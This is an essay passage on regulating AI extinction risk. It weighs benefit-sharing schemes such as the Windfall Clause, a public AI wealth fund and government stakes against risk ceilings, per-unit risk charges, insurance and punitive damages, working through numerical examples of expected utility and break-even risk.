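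The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose Carla, a translator, would lose her job to weak AI and get little in return, but would get a good income and better medicine from powerful AI. David, a shopkeeper, would welcome weak AI's tools but hate living in a world run by machines.

| | No advanced AI | Weak AI | Powerful AI | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla's utility | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
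| David's utility | 1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Carla's probabilities if people build AI | – | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| David's probabilities if people build AI | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under Carla's beliefs, building AI gives her an expected utility of 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08. Under David's, it gives him 1.1. Both figures are higher than the 1 they each have now, so both vote to build. But each accepts the gamble only because of beliefs that the other thinks are false. Carla's expected utility would be 0.8 if she shared David's beliefs, and David's would be 0.63 if he shared hers.

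Carla and David's combined utility is 2 without advanced AI, 1.9 with weak AI, 1.9 with powerful AI and 0 if everyone dies. Someone who judged by the total would therefore refuse to build AI whatever they learned about it. Under Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's rule, that one should choose now what one would choose with full information, that person should refuse now, even though Carla and David would die together in an extinction.

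Mongin himself concludes only that spurious unanimity gives an observer no reason to favour or oppose what people agree on. He also separates whether an option is better from whether a democratic decision is legitimate. Carla and David's vote might give a government the authority to go ahead with the gamble, even if the vote doesn't show that the gamble is good for them.

Even agreement on the probability can mislead. Mongin shows this with two people who draw balls from an urn, and a similar case could arise with AI safety tests. Suppose an AI system will cause a catastrophe if and only if two safeguards are both faulty, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being faulty. Two companies test one safeguard each and privately tell a regulator how likely they think a catastrophe is. A company that finds no fault will say zero. A company that finds a fault will say 5 per cent, because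 the other safeguard probably works. If both companies say 5 per cent, both safeguards are faulty and the system will cause a catastrophe.

If both companies put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent, they agree that it is unlikely. But a regulator who knows how they reached their figures can work out that both safeguards are faulty, so the catastrophe is certain. The companies would realize this too if they told each other their estimates.

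## Permission to impose the risk on condition that the gains are shared

A regulator who knew exactly how likely an AI system was to cause a catastrophe would still have to decide whether a company could release the system, and on what terms. One obvious term is a *benefit-sharing condition*, which permits a risky activity only if whoever profits from it shares the gains with everyone exposed to the risk.

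Requiring companies to share the gains might answer part of the complaint that a few of them create the danger while most people get little for bearing it. Researchers, politicians and AI companies have already designed ways to share AI's gains. These are mainly meant to address inequality and unemployment rather than extinction, but they give some idea of what a regulator could require and in which outcomes the money would arrive.

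### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise now to give away part of any extreme profits they make later. The pledge works like an income tax, except that the rate depends on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band that the company gives away |
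|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | none |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent on the next $2.4 trillion and 20 per cent on the remaining $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion.

Signing the pledge would cost a company little today. If it has a 1 per cent chance of ever making such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million, only 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They think American company law would therefore allow the pledge, since courts judge a company's decisions by what they were worth at the time. Facebook could likewise grant Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005 that later made him more than $5.3 billion.

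The pledge is cheap for companies because they would have to pay in so few outcomes. They would pay nothing if everyone died or in many of the worlds without a catastrophe. For example, if ten companies each made profits of just under 0.1 per cent of gross world product, their combined profits would be almost 1 per cent of it, but none of them would owe anything.

Even when the clause pays, each person's share may be small. Divided among ten billion people, $488 billion is about $49 each, or 0.18 per cent of average output per person. If a year of life is worth six times that output, similar to Jones's figure for consumption, the payment raises the value of life by only 0.03 per cent, which by the break-even formula would justify a risk of at most 0.03 per cent. The money would matter more to people in poor countries, and O'Keefe and colleagues see the chance to spend it abroad as an advantage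 over ordinary taxes.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest using the money to help people who lose their jobs to automation. For that harm, the clause resembles fire insurance, because an unemployed worker is still alive to receive the payment. They add that it would be wrong for a few companies to keep the windfall when humanity at large had "borne the risk". This is a good reason to share the gains if humanity survives, but extinction would leave no one to share them.

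### Public funds and public stakes

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, has a much lower threshold and would apply to any company whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. Each company would have to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of the company's equity. Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's market value each year on direct payments or on services such as health care and housing.

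Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund's payments would start at more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America. Unlike the Windfall Clause, the fund would not have to wait for extreme profits, so people might receive payments for years before a catastrophe. But the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares. If the money came from company dividends instead, the fund would need $350 billion a year, and the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total because other shareholders would own half of the stock.

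The payments would also rise and fall with share prices. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a precedent, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 but $1,000 in 2025. Sanders's office argues that if AI companies lose value, they will bear the losses and not the government. That is true of the government's budget, but if the fund lost half its value, the public's payments would also fall by half.

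OpenAI also favours a public fund, which it proposes in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) among ideas it describes as early and exploratory. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Market Intelligence*, the fund could invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes a more specific idea, still at a very preliminary stage, in which OpenAI would give the US government 5 per cent of the company. OpenAI hopes other AI companies will do the same, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would.

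President Trump said in June that public stakes would "make 'em rich", as Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported. A 5 per cent stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $150 billion. If the government paid out 5 per cent of that each year, every American would get about $22.

| Proposal | Example | Yearly payment per person | Highest risk that the payment alone could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
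| Windfall Clause | One company earns $5 trillion | $49 | 0.03% |
| Sanders's fund | A fund worth $7 trillion | $1,029 | 0.4% |
| 5 per cent stake | One company worth $3 trillion | $22 | 0.009% |

The last two rows use Jones's value of $250,000 for a year of an American's life, and all three assume that the payments continue for as long as people would otherwise have lived. None of the three payments would justify a risk anywhere near 10 per cent. Cures and cheaper goods could be worth far more than these dividends, so a serious benefit-sharing condition would have to cover access to medicine as well as money. It would also have to reach other countries, because Sanders's fund would pay Americans, while about 96 per cent of the people who would die in an extinction live elsewhere.

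### What sharing changes

Suppose a developer and one other person both face a risk of extinction from the developer's AI. If the AI succeeds, the developer gains as much as their existing life is worth, while the other person gets slightly cheaper goods, a gain worth 2 per cent of their existing life. The developer should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent, but the other person should accept no more than about 2 per cent.

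Now suppose a tax redistributes the gains so that each of them gets 0.2. The total gain is smaller, perhaps because the tax discourages investment, but both should now accept a risk of up to about 17 per cent. The table compares the two arrangements at a 10 per cent risk.

| | Developer | Other person |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility without AI | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility with AI, gains not shared | 1.8 | 0.918 |
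| Expected utility with AI, gains shared | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Utility if the catastrophe happens, shared or not | 0 | 0 |

Sharing the gains turns a bad gamble into a good one for the other person, and it can make the developer more cautious. At a 30 per cent risk, a developer who expected to gain 1 would want to go ahead, but one who expected to gain only 0.2 would not. The bottom row stays the same however they divide the gains.

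A benefit-sharing condition meant to make a risk worthwhile should set a minimum gain for each person, not a minimum share of profits. At a 10 per cent risk, each person's gain must be worth at least a ninth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. Half of a company's profits might fall well short of that when divided among eight billion people, but a cheap cure for most diseases might meet it even if the company kept all its profits.

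Even a generous share does not supply consent, any more than the promise of a cure did for the kidnapper's victim.

### A ceiling on the risk

Redistributing the gains does not directly make an AI system safer. A regulator could instead limit the risk itself, and physicists have argued about where such a limit should be. Around 2000, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think it would not. Two teams also used astronomical evidence, such as the survival of the Moon, to calculate how large the risk could be. One team's main result was that the risk was below one in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life.

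Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thought a one-in-50-million risk of killing everyone was far from reassuring. With six billion people alive, it amounts to 120 expected deaths, and he was sure politicians would never have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

Kent also compared the collider with British rules for nuclear waste, which allow at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an accident that kills about five people. If the limit becomes stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, the yearly risk of extinction must be below one in a million billion. Kent argued for a limit well below that, and suggested dividing it by another ten million if future generations count as much as people now alive.

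A 10 per cent risk in one year would be 100 trillion times Kent's limit, before any allowance for future generations. Even the strict ceiling of 0.001 per cent per century that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for AI is 100 million times as high as Kent's.

People objected that Kent counted the potential harm but not the benefits of taking the risk. He called this partly fair, but replied that the example of 120 certain deaths already accounted for the benefits, since people would refuse to allow those deaths however interested they were in the physics. He accepted that a discovery might one day save many lives, and that this could justify some risk. But physicists would then have to argue that the risk was worth taking rather than that it was negligible.

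This reply is much stronger for colliders than for AI. Hardly anyone would let an experiment kill 120 people to learn about particles, but many might accept those deaths for a treatment that prevented even a small fraction of the 62 million deaths each year. A ceiling on AI risk might therefore reasonably be higher than Kent's.

Kent's advice about how to set a limit on risk is easier to apply to AI. He wanted people to agree on the limit well before anyone had an experiment to defend, and to involve experts with no stake in the answer. The other team of physicists at first wrote that an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the remark after Kent criticized it.

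Kent also argued that we should judge an upper bound on a risk as if it were the actual risk. If an AI company can show only that its system has less than a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, it has not met a 1 per cent ceiling, even though the true risk might be zero.

Some physicists would have accepted an artificial risk of extinction if it was smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that the far larger number of deaths from natural causes would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year. The same reply applies to AI, unless AI would also reduce the natural risk of extinction.

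### Charges, insurance and near misses

A charge for each unit of risk would give a developer a reason to keep reducing the risk, whereas a ceiling gives it no such reason once it has met the ceiling. In *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, Cooter (2003) explains how courts could price a loss that money cannot make good, such as the death of a child. He argues that they should base damages on what reasonable people spend to avoid small risks, much as governments do to find the value of a statistical life, rather than on the sum that would leave the parents just as happy.

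A company that expects to pay those damages has reason to take as much care with other people's lives as a reasonable person would. Cooter finds that, with ideal insurance markets, courts could get the same result by charging the company whenever it exposes someone to the risk. For extinction, only the charge for exposure could work, because nobody could collect damages afterwards.

At a charge of $10 million per expected death, a one-in-a-million risk to 340 million Americans would cost a developer $3.4 billion. A large company could afford that, but no company could afford the $34 trillion charge for a 1 per cent risk. With $1 trillion to spend, a company could pay for a risk of about one in 3,400. The charge would therefore also limit how much risk a developer could impose.

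The charge can make developers more careful even if the government keeps the money, so unlike an advance payment, it does not have to reach the people at risk. But somebody has to measure the risk, and estimates differ so widely that a company and a regulator could disagree by trillions of dollars. Cooter also doubts that every risk has a price, and says that perhaps no amount of money is worth risking a war that destroys humanity.

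Governments could also require AI companies to buy liability insurance, as many require drivers to. An insurer would want to inspect a company's safety measures and would charge careless companies more. But it would have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because no one would be left to make a claim.

Suppose a policy covers $10 billion of damage, and there is a 1 per cent chance of an accident that large during the year. The fair premium is $100 million. If the company then releases a system that has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone immediately, the fair premium falls to $90 million, because there is a 10 per cent chance that the insurer will never have to pay anybody. Compulsory insurance would reduce the risk of extinction only if the precautions that prevented smaller accidents also helped to prevent extinction.

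The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm that its developer can pay for, but the same failure could easily have been catastrophic. The damages would reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the law would have to change. Weil would also make insurance compulsory, so that companies would be more likely to be able to pay.

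Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which in the example above is an expected loss of $3.4 billion. If there is also a 10 per cent chance of a near miss that ends in court, an award of $34 billion would make the developer's expected payment equal to that loss. If the chance of a near miss is only 1 per cent, the award would have to be $340 billion, which might bankrupt the company. If the system would give no warning before it killed everyone, nobody would ever be able to sue the developer.

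Companies would pay punitive damages, like Windfall Clause contributions, only in worlds where people survived. But Weil's proposal does not depend on payment after a catastrophe, because the damages are meant to make developers more careful beforehand. The damages could also encourage developers to hide near misses, so governments would need to require companies to report those incidents.

### Whether official commitments cover risk or gains

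Official commitments have tended to treat the risk and the gains separately. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not keep its risks below them. These thresholds act as a ceiling on risk, but each company chooses its own. The companies also said they would use AI to help with the world's greatest challenges, but they did not promise to share their profits. The Windfall Clause and the 5 per cent stake share profits without limiting the risk.

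Sanders's bill covers both. A seven-person commission would cast the fund's votes and appoint directors to company boards. Its duties would include promoting public safety, along with worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. With half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution that needed a majority. However, a duty to promote safety does not set a limit on acceptable risk.

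### Whether a share makes the public careful or eager

Someone promised a share of AI's gains has more reason to accept the risk. In the developer example, sharing raised the other person's break-even risk from 2 to 17 per cent. The higher figure is reasonable if the gain really is 0.2, but voters would be making a mistake if they accepted a 10 per cent risk in return for $22 a year.

Giving the public a share of AI's gains is a popular idea. Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) describes a survey in which 69 per cent of respondents supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund. The survey results don't show whether respondents would accept more risk in return. Some politicians, however, connect dividends with public acceptance of AI. The British MP Liam Byrne begins *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) with the growing opposition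 to data centres in America, and proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines and share the wealth.

Governments may become more eager too. Axios points out that a 5 per cent stake would give the US government a vested interest in deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. According to Tom's Hardware, news of the offer came days after Washington had delayed an OpenAI model. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that Sanders's plan would give the government an incentive to make sure AI companies never fail. The bill would forbid the fund from bailing them out, but officials could still help them by regulating them lightly.

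The financial incentive ought to be small compared with the lives at stake. Suppose a government owns 5 per cent of a company worth $3 trillion, and delaying a new model would lower the company's value by a tenth. The delay costs the government $15 billion, or $150 billion if it owns half. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a delay that reduces Americans' risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth $340 billion. A government that valued lives this way should therefore choose the delay in either case, although its accounts would show only the financial loss.

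Some people expect public ownership to have the opposite effect. The American Action Forum describes a growing view in both parties that government involvement could make AI companies behave more responsibly. It objects that putting the government in the boardroom would slow innovation, but people worried about a 10 per cent risk of extinction might welcome slower innovation.

Which effect is larger probably depends on what the public owns. Non-voting shares give people a reason to want high profits but no power to demand safety, while voting shares combined with a clear duty to limit risk could make companies more careful. Spreading the fund across many businesses, as OpenAI suggests, might also help, because people's dividends would depend less on whether any one company could release a dangerous system.

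### Why developers may accept more risk than others

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains that someone who strongly opposes human extinction might still risk it because most of the harm would fall on other people. In one of its examples, a developer believes there is a 1 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous enough to threaten humanity. The developer cares a lot about humanity's future, but not ten times as much as about their own career, which cancelling the project would badly damage. If the danger is decades away, the developer can also enjoy the rewards first.

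Developers may also believe that a competitor will build the system if they don't. Suppose one company will go ahead regardless, with a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and a rival's entry would raise the risk to 11 per cent. Let the rival's owner have a baseline utility of 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't. Survival would also bring the owner a gain of 1 from joining or 0.02 from staying out. Joining then has an expected utility of 0.89 × 2, or 1.78, compared with 0.9 × 1.02, or about 0.92, for staying out.

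If a rule instead gave everyone a gain of 0.2 whichever company succeeded, joining the race would be worth 1.068 to the rival's owner and staying out would be worth 1.08, so the owner should stay out. Sharing can therefore make a catastrophe less likely by reducing the prize that companies race for. This seems a better safety argument for sharing than any appeal to compensation.

However, the gains would have to be shared almost equally. If the rival's owner could keep a gain of just 0.22 by joining, while everyone else got 0.2, joining would again be better. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause so that companies would always have an incentive to earn more, and a company that made $5 trillion would keep more than 90 per cent of it.

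Some developers accept a risk because they think it is lower than other people do. Suppose five companies could each build the same system, and they estimate its risk at 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 per cent. If each would launch at any risk below 5 per cent, the most optimistic company will launch the system, even though the average estimate is 10 per cent.

### A ceiling or a trade-off

A regulator could combine limits on risk with sharing in two ways. A *ceiling rule* would forbid any system whose risk was above a fixed limit and require developers to share the gains from systems below it. A *trade-off rule* would allow more risk if developers gave the people exposed to it a larger gain, with no fixed limit.

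Suppose the ceiling on extinction risk is 1 per cent, and a new system has a 5 per cent risk of causing extinction but would otherwise make everyone's life 50 per cent better, mostly through new medicines. The trade-off rule would allow it, since everyone's expected utility would rise from 1 to 1.425. The ceiling rule would make people wait until the system was safer, and some of them would die of diseases the system could have cured. If all adults understood the odds and wanted to go ahead, the regulator could hardly claim to be refusing for their sake. It could still refuse on behalf of children and future generations, who cannot consent.

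The trade-off rule, however, depends on a forecast of the gains, which would probably come from the company seeking permission. If a system would add 0.05 to the value of life, the break-even risk is 4.8 per cent, but a developer who persuaded the regulator that the gain was 0.5 could get permission for a risk of up to 33 per cent. Under the ceiling rule, exaggerating the gain would not raise the permitted risk, though developers could understate the risk under either rule. The regulator could fine the company if the gains fell short, but it could not reverse an extinction.

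With a ceiling on risk, the regulator also doesn't have to choose a utility curvature or a value for a year of life each time a company applies, although setting the ceiling requires some view about how much AI's benefits are worth. The ceiling should apply to AI development as a whole, because small risks from many systems add up to a large one.

A regulator should not approve every system below the ceiling either. At a 1 per cent risk, each person needs a gain of about 0.01 to make the risk worthwhile. At Jones's value for a year of life, that is about $2,500 a year for an American, more than twice what Sanders's fund would pay at first.

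For now, the ceiling rule seems the better choice, because people disagree widely about the risks and the gains, and because the companies that know most about them would profit from understating the risks or overstating the gains. But a fixed ceiling could become hard to defend if safety research stalled. If nobody could reduce the risk below 5 per cent, a 1 per cent ceiling would mean giving up the new medicines for good, and people might reasonably vote to raise it.
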